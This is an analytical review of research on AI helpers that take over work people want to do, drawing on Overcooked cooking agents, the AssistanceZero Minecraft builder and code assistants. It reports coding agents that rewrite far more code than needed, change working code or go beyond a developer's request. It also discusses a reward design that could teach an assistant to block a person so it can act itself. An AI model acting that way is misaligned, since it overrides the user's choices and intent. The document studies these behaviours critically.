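Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on questionnaires, since the recordings show little cooperation. They also note that some players preferred to act independently. This suggests that the players may have been right, and that the count may have missed some of the help they received. An agent that fills the other pot or moves out of the way is responding to its partner, but neither action passes an onion across the counter. The questionnaire can't show which reading is correct, because its questions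 were about working together, not about whether the agent had done something the player wanted to do.

### Three games with the same numbers

A person and a trained agent playing Counter Circuit make four soups and earn 80 points without any useful hand-offs. The person attempts one hand-off by putting an onion on the counter, but nobody picks it up.

In one game that fits these numbers, the agent makes all four soups. The person fetches an onion, finds both pots full, puts it down and spends the rest of the round looking for something to do. If the person wanted to cook, this is takeover. In another game, each player looks after one pot and makes two soups. The person may be happy with this, and may have put the onion down only to pick up a plate. In a third game, the person makes all four soups while the agent wanders around holding a dish. The person is doing too much and might have welcomed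 an agent that took over some of the work.

Measuring idle time would help to separate the first game from the third. But to recognise takeover, an observer would need to follow the episode step by step and see who filled the pots, who served, and whether the person started towards a task and turned back because the agent had got there first. Neither averages across players nor a correlation between points and hand-offs can show this.

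The evidence from Biswas and colleagues most strongly supports the narrow claim that good scores do not show whether an agent responds when someone offers it an onion. Low interdependence is a reason to look at an episode more closely, but it does not measure how often agents took over.

### Newer agents and open jobs

*PopGen* (2026) tested an agent trained with a newer method than the four in that study. The agent played 50 episodes with each of several scripted cooks that did only part of the job, and it took on the work its partner left undone. When the partner fetched dishes and served soup but never touched an onion, the agent put about five onions into the pot per episode and served nothing. When the partner filled and started the pots but never served, the agent served about eight soups.

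An ordinary self-play agent did much worse. It served soup for the partner that filled the pots, but did almost nothing when the partner was already serving. With a partner that put ingredients in the pot but did not start cooking them, the agent fetched more than 22 dishes per episode and never served a soup. FCP and MEP agents also only plated soup.

The player with the empty plate needed this kind of agent, one that leaves serving to a partner who serves. But the division of work was unusually clear in this test, because each scripted partner had jobs it never did. A person who fills one pot and then heads for a plate gives the agent much less evidence of which jobs they will do. The scripted partners also had no preferences the agent could frustrate, so the test shows that an agent can adapt to a partner's habits, but not that it would give up a faster delivery for the partner's sake.

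*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. When paired with people in Counter Circuit and another of the original kitchens, the resulting agent earned more points than FCP, MEP and three other agents. Players also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. These results suggest that the poor results in Biswas and colleagues' study should not be taken as typical of trained agents.

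In the same study, the agent's internal state contained more and more information about its partner's skill as an episode went on, which could matter for beginners. When the partners were people, the skill level researchers read from that state loosely matched the experience the players reported. In one situation with simulated partners, the agent also changed its behavior to suit the partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to bring another, but with a poorly trained one, it went to a different pot and added the last onion itself so that at least one soup would start cooking.

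Relying less on weak partners is sensible if the agent's aim is to score points. But a beginner may want to finish a soup because they are still learning, and an agent that behaves this way would give them fewer chances. The evidence for this change in behaviour comes from simulated partners, not people, so whether beginners actually get fewer steps to do is an open question, and scores and ratings alone would not answer it.

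### People who took over more of the deliveries

One recent experiment did record who made the deliveries when people played repeatedly with the same agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software for running such experiments in a web browser. The researchers tested it with a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room. Their agent had trained by self-play and did not change during the experiment. After excluding people who were almost entirely inactive or had left the page, they had 23 participants, who each played 20 episodes with the agent. Another 36 people played in pairs.

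The human pairs improved steadily. The pairs of a person and the agent showed no significant change in how many dishes they delivered, but the people made a growing share of the deliveries.

McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the flat score to the agent's ability to do most of the task alone. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per episode, far more than a person and the agent together. People probably kept improving at the game, but their improvement could have little effect on the total. The researchers also observe that people seemed to prefer delivering dishes over filling the pot with onions, though this made no visible difference to the score.

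The shift could mean that people wanted to serve and gradually took the job back from the agent. It could also mean that they had become quick enough to reach soups the agent used to take, or had learned where the agent left them a chance to serve. Pay may also have played a part, since participants could earn a bonus of 3 cents for each dish delivered. Anyone who thought the bonus covered only their own deliveries had a reason to serve, whether they enjoyed it or not.

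Because the total stayed flat, the experiment also doesn't show how many points people would have given up to serve. McDonald and Gonzalez describe it as a demonstration of their software, not a definitive psychological study. Their earlier experiment gives more direct evidence of what people want, because players could discourage the agent from making deliveries and so chose the division of work themselves.

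## What happens when a helper builds the house in Minecraft?

The Overcooked researchers mostly looked at points and hand-offs. Laidlaw and colleagues also counted the person's actions and how much the assistant built in their Minecraft game. They treated fewer actions by the person as a sign of success. This makes sense if the person wants a finished house with little effort, but not if they want to build it themselves.

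### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

A person and an assistant build a small house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position holds one of nine kinds of block or air. At every time step, each player can wait, move one position, place a block or break one within reach. Both have unlimited blocks. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions.

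The target houses came from an earlier collection, whose builders could build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank many of the larger houses to fit the grid, then trained the assistant on some houses and tested it on others.

The reward depends on d, the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current building into the target:

reward = d before the step − d after the step

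A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever makes it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its text gives the signs used here.)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to d at the start minus d at the end, because the intermediate distances cancel out. Completing a house that needs 200 placements therefore earns a return of 200 whether the person placed all the blocks or none, just as the soup score in Overcooked did not depend on who served.

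Training also used a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so a correct block that arrives ten steps later counts for only 0.60 of a point. As in the kitchen, this favours having each step done by whoever can do it sooner, unless the assistant has other useful work. If the person is about to place a window, the pair gains more when the assistant works on a wall than when it places the window first. But if the window is the only block left and the assistant can get there sooner, the pair gains more when the assistant places it.

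### How AssistanceZero decides what to build

Laidlaw and colleagues developed the AssistanceZero algorithm for this game. It uses a neural network to estimate, from the episode so far, the probability of each block type at every position in the target house and the probability of each action the person might take next.

The algorithm then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. For each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws one for the person from the predicted probabilities, and estimates the reward from the predicted house. During training, the software has access to the real target house and the person's real actions, so it can correct both predictions.

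The assistant loses a point for each wrong block, so it has a reason to wait when it is unsure. If only the immediate reward counts, a block that is 90 percent likely to be right earns an average of 0.8 points, and one that is 50 percent likely to be right averages zero. Laidlaw and colleagues note that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the target, but adding the final decorations takes specific information. This should make the assistant most active on the predictable parts of the house, which many people may be glad to hand over, as programmers are glad to hand over boilerplate.

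However, a person can still want to build a part that is predictable. The second half of a symmetrical roof is easy to predict once the person has built the first half, but they may have been looking forward to finishing it.

The assistant had little chance to learn about people's wishes to do some of the building themselves, because it trained with a model of a human player. To make the model, the researchers recorded 18 episodes with five people. In nine, the person built alone, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently, and in the other nine an experienced player helped. The final model combined imitation of these recordings with planning for the game's reward. It built at roughly a real person's pace, completing 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. But its planning valued a correct block at one point no matter who placed it, so the model had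 no incentive to place a particular block itself.

### Results with the simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues used three measures: the share of the house completed, the number of blocks the human model placed or broke, and the share of the house the assistant built. They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict the builder's next action, and acted when it was confident, much like code completion. The second was the first with further training to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

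| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Completion rose from 90.0 to 92.6 percent, a small gain given AssistanceZero's margin of error of 2.4 points. The human model also took 66 fewer actions, a 27 percent drop, which is a clearer result.

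Nearly all of that drop in human actions seems to come from the assistant doing the work instead. Of the 92.6 percent of the house that was completed, the assistant built 26.0 percentage points and the human model built the other 66.6, using 179 actions. Working alone, the model needed 245 actions to complete 90.0 percent, and at that rate 66.6 percent would have taken about 181. The assistant therefore did not make the model's own building noticeably more efficient, for example by preventing mistakes. The fall in human actions and the rise in the assistant's share reflect nearly the same result.

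We can't tell from either number which quarter of the house the assistant built. It could have dug the foundation and filled in the walls, or built the roof and the porch.

### Sixteen people and five identical houses

Laidlaw and colleagues then paid 16 people $20 each to test the assistant. Each participant got a different house and built it five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, the participant worked once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the assistant that imitated a human helper, and once with a human expert. The order varied between participants. The expert had not seen the houses before either. The researchers told participants nothing about the assistants, not even whether they differed.

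After building with each helper, participants rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. These results are good evidence that AssistanceZero can help real people copy a house it has never seen, which the imitation-trained assistant mostly failed to do.

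The study's results are much weaker evidence about takeover. The participants had not chosen the house, and the blueprint already showed every part of it, so they had no design decisions to keep for themselves. By the fourth or fifth copy, even someone who likes building might be happy to let an assistant finish the walls. The study therefore can't show which tasks these people would have kept for themselves if they had been building a house of their own.

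The expert's higher rating for overall helpfulness is also hard to interpret because it doesn't separate two possible explanations. An experienced player may be better at noticing which part someone wants to build, but may also just make fewer mistakes.

The questionnaire came closer to the subject when it asked participants how much they agreed that they wanted the assistant to be less active in placing and breaking blocks, and that they preferred building with it to building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues chart the average answers but do not discuss them. The statements also did not distinguish between parts of the house, so someone who wanted more help with the walls and none with the roof had no good way to answer.

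### When is doing less an improvement?

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the ideal result as a house that is at least as complete and takes fewer human actions. Suppose someone wants to spend an evening building a house. They lay out the first few rows, and the assistant correctly works out the rest and builds it while they watch. The house is complete, the person has taken very few actions, and the assistant has built nearly everything, so all three measures are close to their best possible values. But the person didn't get to spend the evening building.

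In a summary for general readers, Laidlaw and colleagues say that their assistant lets people build houses "with less effort". This describes the study fairly, since participants had to reproduce a fixed design, and counting actions is a sensible way to measure saved labour. But the count is misleading when the person enjoys placing the blocks.

Minecraft is a likely place for an assistant to take over tasks people wanted to do themselves. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, list building among the things that players "do for fun". They wanted an assistant that was fun to play with and took requests mainly through the game's chat. In one of their examples, the player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall, then interrupts the work to ask for every other block to be red. Here the player explicitly asks the assistant to build the tower, whereas AssistanceZero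 has to use the player's movements and blocks to decide what to build.

*Talking-to-Build* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a chat-based builder of this kind with 30 people. The study asked players about engagement, challenge and sense of control after each task, rather than counting their actions. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the game experience 3.36 on average when they made requests in ordinary language and 3.00 when they typed exact commands. Players also ranked the chat version higher for controllability on complex tasks.

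Ratings like these are a useful addition to a count of actions because they could fall when a helper does too much. But in both versions the player typed an instruction and the software carried it out, so the comparison doesn't show whether players would have found it more enjoyable to place the blocks themselves.

Other recent work on assistance still assumes that the person only cares about the result. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper in a simpler construction game, where a simulated person wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and scores the helper by how much it speeds up the job. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and learn to increase a common reward. Its algorithms come with guarantees about how close the pair gets to the best joint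 strategy, as measured by that reward.

### An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks

Before developing AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a standard training method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). With the shared reward, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Its reward also depended on the person's actions, which it could influence only indirectly. The researchers therefore tried rewarding the assistant only for its own placements and removals.

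In a footnote, they warn that this variant could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to prevent the person from acting so that it could act instead. Under the shared reward, the assistant also earns a point when the person places a correct block, but under the variant it earns nothing for that block and has one fewer left to place. If the house needs 200 blocks and the person places 150, the assistant can place only 50. It could earn more by placing blocks before the person can, or by standing where the person needs to go, since two players can't occupy the same position.

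In the tests, the variant, an assistant rewarded for its own actions, still built very little. The tests used a weaker human model, which completed 70.8 percent of a house alone with 200 actions. The variant built 3.5 percent of the house, and the human model again took 200 actions. With an additional training signal for placing the right type of block, the variant built 7.2 percent and the human model took 191 actions. AssistanceZero, which used the shared reward, built 27 percent with the same human model. These figures don't show the variant pushing the human model aside, but an assistant this weak could hardly have done so. The warning is still a reasonable prediction about what a more capable assistant might learn.

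If a capable assistant learned to block the person, the three measures could make the assistant look successful. The person would take fewer actions, the assistant would build more, and the pair might complete just as much of the house.

The shared reward avoids this incentive because the assistant loses points when it delays a person who is building correctly. But the assistant still has an incentive to take over placing a block when it can do so sooner than the person.

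### The wall that was too tall

People can steer AssistanceZero while they play. In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues' study, the assistant built the stone walls of a house one block too tall. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then changed its estimate of the height and helped break the others.

A single removal could have this effect because the network predicts the whole house. If one block at the top of a wall is wrong, its neighbours at the same height are probably wrong too. These corrections impressed participants, who did not have to break every block or explain the mistake.

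This is good evidence that people can steer what the assistant builds, but not that they can keep part of the building for themselves. The game has no action for telling the assistant to leave the roof alone. If a player breaks the assistant's roof blocks to build the roof themselves, the assistant can only treat this as a correction to the design, so it may stop building the roof for a while or help remove more of it. When the player starts putting the same blocks back, the assistant has evidence that they belong there and a reason to join in again. The study would count the player's extra actions against the assistant as unhelpfulness, without recording why the player took them.

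An assistant could also learn about a player over several episodes. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and uses a recording of each finished episode to train an updated version. Repeated play might reveal a player's habits, such as always starting with the roof, but these are harder to see when the assistant has already done part of the work. If it finishes the roof every time, the recordings will contain few examples of the player finishing one.

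## What happens when a code assistant rewrites the user's work?

The Minecraft assistant mostly adds blocks to a house that the person is still building. A code assistant often works on a program that someone has already written, so it can also replace what they made.

Zhu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a function with an off-by-one error, meaning that a count or position was wrong by one. Changing one line would have fixed the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests for the problem.

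A code assistant over-edits when its repair works but changes more code than necessary. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same faulty function to repair, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. The fault didn't require a rewrite, so the difference came from the models.

### Why tests miss it

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. If a programmer's function has a bug, a code assistant can pass the test by correcting one line or by replacing the whole function. Similarly, a soup in the video game Overcooked earns 20 points whoever serves it. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), a study of five collections of programming tasks, points out that a passing result does not show the scope of a change. A bug fix can be a small correction in one file or a change to a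 component that many files share.

Tests can also miss changes in what the program does. One of the programs in Zhu and colleagues' study recorded how busy a computer's processor was and wrote each measurement on its own line in a file. GPT-5.5 repaired the planted faults but also made the program collect all the measurements and write them as a single list. The tests still passed, but another program that read the file line by line would probably have stopped working.

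Even when nothing breaks, the programmer has to read the new code to find out what changed and whether it is safe. Checking a one-line repair takes a moment.

### How much more did the models change?

The 400 problems in the study are Python functions, about ten lines long on average, each with one or two planted bugs that make the tests fail. In half the problems, the smallest repair changes a single token, such as a name, an operator or a bracket.

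To measure the size of a repair, Zhu and colleagues count the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the faulty function to the repaired one, and divide by the length of the longer version. They then subtract the size of the smallest repair:

excess change = size of the model's repair − size of the smallest repair

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest repair has a size of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 60 others makes 61 changes and ends up with 160 tokens, so its repair has a size of 61/160, or 0.38. This exceeds the smallest repair by 0.37.

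The table shows results for some of the models without extended reasoning. The excess is an average over repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess change | Excess change when asked to preserve the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0% | 0.097 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
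| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 0.285 |

In a 100-token function with one wrong token, GPT-5.5 would make about 43 unneeded token changes at its average rate, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 8. Companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date. But the results show that a model can fix most of the faults and still rewrite a lot, and that accurate fixes can be small.

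The measure agrees well with programmers' judgments. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. Where most of them had a preference, they judged the repair with less excess change more faithful to the original in 97 percent of cases and easier to review in 95 percent. However, they hadn't written the programs, so the comparison doesn't show how programmers feel about losing their own code.

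A large excess is not always a fault. An annotator examined 100 working repairs with a large excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

Most of the largest rewrites added checks for problems that the task didn't mention, or solved the whole task in a different way. About a third changed the program's outputs or side effects, as in the processor example, and nearly a quarter added features such as extra plots. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if someone had asked them for robust code, when the task was to recover what the programmer meant.

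### Asking for smaller changes

The simplest remedy is to ask the assistant to preserve the user's code. The ordinary request in the study ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the alternative added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the added instruction cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 without reducing the share of repairs that passed, which rose from 81.5 to 83.7 percent.

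The ordinary request may have encouraged some of the rewriting, because "complete my function" suggests that the function is unfinished. The first set of figures is therefore a less certain guide to what happens when a programmer asks for a bug fix.

A stricter request had a larger effect. With Qwen3-14B, the extra words reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a limit of three edited lines reduced it to 0.024. The model was slightly less likely to repair the fault with the stricter limit than with the milder wording. Extended reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others.

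Asking a model for minimal edits doesn't prevent all unnecessary changes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also plants faults in working programs and measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edits that were necessary. Leading models passed more than 76 percent of the tests, but their precision stayed below 45 percent even with instructions to debug minimally.

### Training for smaller changes

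Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit into a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using about 4,100 faulty programs. They compared several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, in this case the smallest repairs. In reinforcement learning, it tries 16 repairs for each program and learns from a score:

score = 0.1 − excess change, if the repair passes the tests

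score = −0.2, if it fails

A working repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than one that doesn't work, so the training strongly discourages rewriting.

The researchers then tested the model on the kinds of bug used in its training and on 20 new kinds, such as leaving a loop instead of skipping to the next item. They also gave it a general coding test, on which it had scored 32.6 percent before training.

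| Training method | Familiar faults repaired | New faults repaired | Excess change on new faults | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning did very well on the kinds of faults it was trained on, but fewer than half of its repairs passed on new kinds. It appeared to make very few unnecessary edits on new faults, but that measure covers only the repairs that passed. The model had probably learned to recognise and reverse the particular faults in its training examples. Reinforcement learning scored any working repair by its size, whatever the fault, so it trained the model more generally to leave the rest of the program alone.

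Results from two other methods support this explanation. Both methods trained the model on its own attempts, choosing those with smaller edits, and the resulting models repaired about 78 percent of the new faults. Training the model on its own attempts therefore seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse. But both methods left about twice as much excess change as reinforcement learning and lowered the model's score on the general coding test.

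The habit also carried over to real faults in Java, a language the training hadn't used. A larger model from the same family repaired 14.9 percent of them before reinforcement learning and 14.5 percent after, while its excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. This is encouraging, but a model that repairs so few real faults is not much help to a programmer.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues) also uses reinforcement learning with a reward for small, correct edits. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning designed to preserve existing code.

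### When the code already works

Sometimes a code assistant should leave the code unchanged. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built FixedBench, a test based on 200 real bug reports about open-source Python projects. They applied the correct repair before giving each report to a coding agent, which can read files, edit them and run commands. The agent only had to discover that the bug was already fixed, and it could add tests or comments without penalty.

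Across five models, agents made needless changes to working code in 35 to 65 percent of cases. This happened even though the agents could run the program and look up its history, where the latest entry was the repair. The wording of the request had a large effect on how often they changed the code:

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
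| Edit the code to address the problem | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

An agent may keep making changes even after it finds that the problem no longer exists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in roughly 80 percent of cases under both the third and fourth instructions, but made many more changes under the third. Permission to do nothing reduced the number of changes. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that agents have learned to act because their training consists mostly of tasks that require a change. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by training an agent differently.

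Permission to leave code alone can also make an agent more likely to miss needed repairs. In 150 further tasks, the researchers applied a wrong or incomplete repair, so the code still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed it in only 29 percent of cases with the plain bug report and in 19 percent when it had permission to leave the code alone. An agent that edits without checking enough may also miss necessary edits for the same reason.

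A needless edit in FixedBench is not clearly a takeover, because the person who submitted the bug report asked for a repair. But an outdated report can still lead an assistant to change working code that somebody chose to write in a certain way.

### When the user edits the code too

*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the user changes the program while an agent is working on it. It used 200 tasks from the same collection of bug reports as FixedBench, but with the bugs still present.

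For each task, the researchers first identified the important parts of the program by comparing which lines three models read and edited when working alone. Another agent then wrote an edit to one of these parts that looked reasonable but was wrong. The edits averaged seven lines. This produced usable edits for 192 of the tasks, and in 150 of these the researchers confirmed that even the correct repair failed the tests when combined with the edit.

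During the test, software inserts the faulty edit when the agent reaches that part of the program. A simulated user tells the agent that they made the change and want the agent to build on it. If the agent returns to the same code, the software tries to insert the edit again, up to three times in all, and the user's messages become more insistent.

On average, the nine models solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks than when they worked alone. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. The interruption itself doesn't seem to have caused the drop. When the researchers inserted a small edit that helped with the task, seven of the models lost an average of 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 when the edits were faulty.

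Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved alone. The agent left the user's faulty code edit in place in 63.3 percent of these runs and replaced it with something else that was wrong in another 13.9 percent. Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose fewer points.

Deferring to the user is therefore not always right. An assistant that preserved everything the user wrote would do well on the measure of excess change but leave this user with a broken program. Ignoring the user isn't safe either. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the messages as text planted to mislead it and wrote the correct repair, but it left three copies of the user's code in the file, and the tests failed.

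SWE-Touch gives a better score to an agent that quietly removes the user's edit, even though the simulated user explicitly asks the agent to keep it. A good colleague would explain why the edit breaks the program and let the user decide. The tests give no credit for an explanation, and explaining would have achieved little here, because the simulated user had instructions never to express uncertainty. SWE-Touch is a good test of whether agents notice a mistaken edit, but it reveals little about how they handle a disagreement with the user.

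As evidence that people share the work in this way, Tan and colleagues report that 59.0 percent of the sessions in a collection called SWE-chat contain changes attributed to the user. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected these sessions from programmers who had agreed to publicly log their work with coding agents. People wrote all of the committed code, the code saved to the project's history, in 25.0 percent of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in 33.9 percent. The 59.0 percent figure probably comes from adding these two, which gives 58.9 percent. If so, it shows that people often contribute code to the same piece of work as the agent, but not that they edit it while the agent is in the middle of a task.

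### The case for wider edits

A larger repair is sometimes more useful than the smallest one. If the same off-by-one error appears in two functions and the programmer reports only the first, fixing that one satisfies the request but leaves the second function broken. Many programmers would want the assistant to fix both. In 11.6 percent of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent corrected one part of the program but did not make the matching changes in connected code.

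Some tasks also require large changes. In two collections of harder tasks that Tan and colleagues used, the reference repairs change an average of 361 lines in one and 730 in the other. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues apply their measure only to small, local repairs, and not to new features or planned reorganisations of a program.

*Minimal but Complete*, a published rule for programmers, recommends making a change as small as its purpose allows while including the tests and documentation it needs. Reviewers can miss risks in a change that is too large, and they can't make sense of one so small that it contains only half a step. By this standard, fixing the second off-by-one error belongs in the change if the purpose is to correct the calculation throughout the program. The extra plots and input checks in Zhu and colleagues' examples would still be hard to justify.

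The assistant can also fix only the reported fault and mention the one in the second function. The programmer then has to send another message, but they get to decide who fixes that function.

### What programmers objected to

Studies with planted faults and simulated users show what agents do under controlled conditions. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for similar problems in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 5,800 of those sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so this study and the SWE-chat study cover some of the same people.

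They looked for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns revealed by the developer's objection or correction. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. It then rechecked each one and rejected those that the conversation didn't support, which reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

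GPT-5.4 also labelled the type of problem in each episode. In a sample of 100, 84 percent of its labels exactly matched those agreed on by human experts. The most common problem was breaking an explicit instruction, which occurred in 38.3 percent of episodes. Self-initiated overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what the developer asked for, occurred in 10.2 percent, or about 1,640 episodes.

In some of these episodes, the agent comes close to taking over the developer's work. Sometimes a developer asks a question or for an explanation, and the agent treats this as permission to change the code. In other cases, the developer asks for something narrow, and the agent adds infrastructure or reorganises the program. Among episodes with a visible resolution, developers stepped in to undo or finish the work themselves more often after overreach than after any other type of problem.

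The 10 percent is a share of episodes, not of sessions or requests, so it doesn't mean that agents overreach one time in ten. An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to about 131 percent. In 39 percent of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues illustrate a broken instruction with an agent that turned a minimal database change into a full migration, though that case sounds like overreach.

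Unwanted changes were probably more common than the overreach label suggests, because the study misses developers who reverse an edit without objecting in the conversation. The label also excludes extra work that the developer was happy to accept, which a measure of excess change would count. An objection is therefore better evidence of an unwanted change than the number of edited lines, but it doesn't show why the developer minded. They may have wanted to write that part themselves, or they may have been worried about breaking the program or having too much code to review.

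The size of an edit doesn't show whether the assistant took over work the user wanted to do. Suppose a student is trying to find the off-by-one error in their program and asks the assistant what a loop does. The assistant answers and also fixes the error. The fix has zero excess change and the tests pass, but the assistant has done the one thing the student wanted to do. Another programmer might be delighted with 60 new lines of routine checks that they didn't want to type.

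None of these studies asked people beforehand whether they wanted to write the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues come closest, with data on how people responded to the agents' work. Only 59 percent of the code that agents produced remained in the saved version, and people deleted about 30 percent. Users also interrupted unusually often when an agent had just finished a plan and was about to start work. Some may have wanted to write the code themselves, while others may have disliked the plan.

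The same uncertainty applies to the quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the saved code. Some may have wanted to write the code themselves and used the agent only to understand the program, find bugs or manage versions. Others may have asked the agent for code and discarded it because it was no good.

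## Which parts of a task do people want to keep?

The programmers in the previous section could object only after an agent had changed their code. In the 2025 Overcooked experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, players could choose the agent's jobs before a round started. Their choices are clear, but the reasons for them are open to dispute.

### An agent with settings

McDonald and Gonzalez trained the agent with three weights, one each for delivering a dish, putting an onion in a pot and putting soup on a plate. The shared reward was 1 point for every dish delivered. Each time the agent did one of the three jobs, it alone also earned that job's weight, which could be negative. The software drew new random weights for every training episode and included them in the agent's observations, so the agent learned to play differently depending on the weights. A person can later change its behaviour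 by setting them.

Players saw two settings, one for onions and one for deliveries, which covered both plating and carrying. They could set each to "encourage" (a weight of 1), "neutral" (0) or "discourage" (−1). The delivery setting changes what the agent earns from a finished soup, leaving discounting aside:

| Setting for deliveries | Agent plates and delivers | Person plates and delivers |
|---|---|---|
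| Encourage | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Discourage | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The neutral row uses the ordinary shared reward. With "discourage", the agent is 2 points better off if the person serves, far more than the small gain from a faster delivery. The person has set this preference, so the agent doesn't have to infer it.

To test whether this training produced a competent partner, the researchers had 59 people compare the agent, set to neutral, with an ordinary self-play agent. In four of the five kitchens, people delivered more dishes with the new agent and mostly preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one cook can do the three jobs, so varying the weights added little useful variety to the training.

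### Ratings with and without control

In the second experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent. With the controllable version, they chose the settings before each round. With the fixed version, they could see the settings but not change them, and with the hidden version, they couldn't see the settings. Each person played in two kitchens, with three rounds for each version and a tenth round with whichever version they preferred. After every round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale.

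The researchers compared the ratings while holding constant the number of dishes delivered, the kitchen and the settings:

| Comparison | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable rather than hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Fixed rather than hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Controllable rather than fixed | +0.01 | +0.94 | +0.83 |

The last row also controls for how well the agent seemed to follow its settings. The differences of 0.39, 0.18 and 0.01 are too small to distinguish from zero.

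Having a controllable agent rather than a hidden one raised players' enjoyment by about as much as one extra dish, which was associated with a rise of 1.23. Some of this gain may come from players getting the division of work they prefer, rather than from control itself. A player who chooses to discourage the agent from delivering probably wants to deliver, while a player given the same setting at random may not.

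### Predictability or a job of their own?

For the tenth round, players who picked the controllable agent also chose its settings. In three kitchens, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, though other settings scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, they were split between encouraging both jobs and encouraging onions while discouraging deliveries, and neither choice scored best. In Forced Coordination, where the agent had to do both jobs, most players encouraged everything.

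McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that players wanted a predictable partner. An agent set to load onions and avoid deliveries is easier to anticipate than one that might do either. But players who wanted to serve the soup themselves would choose the same settings.

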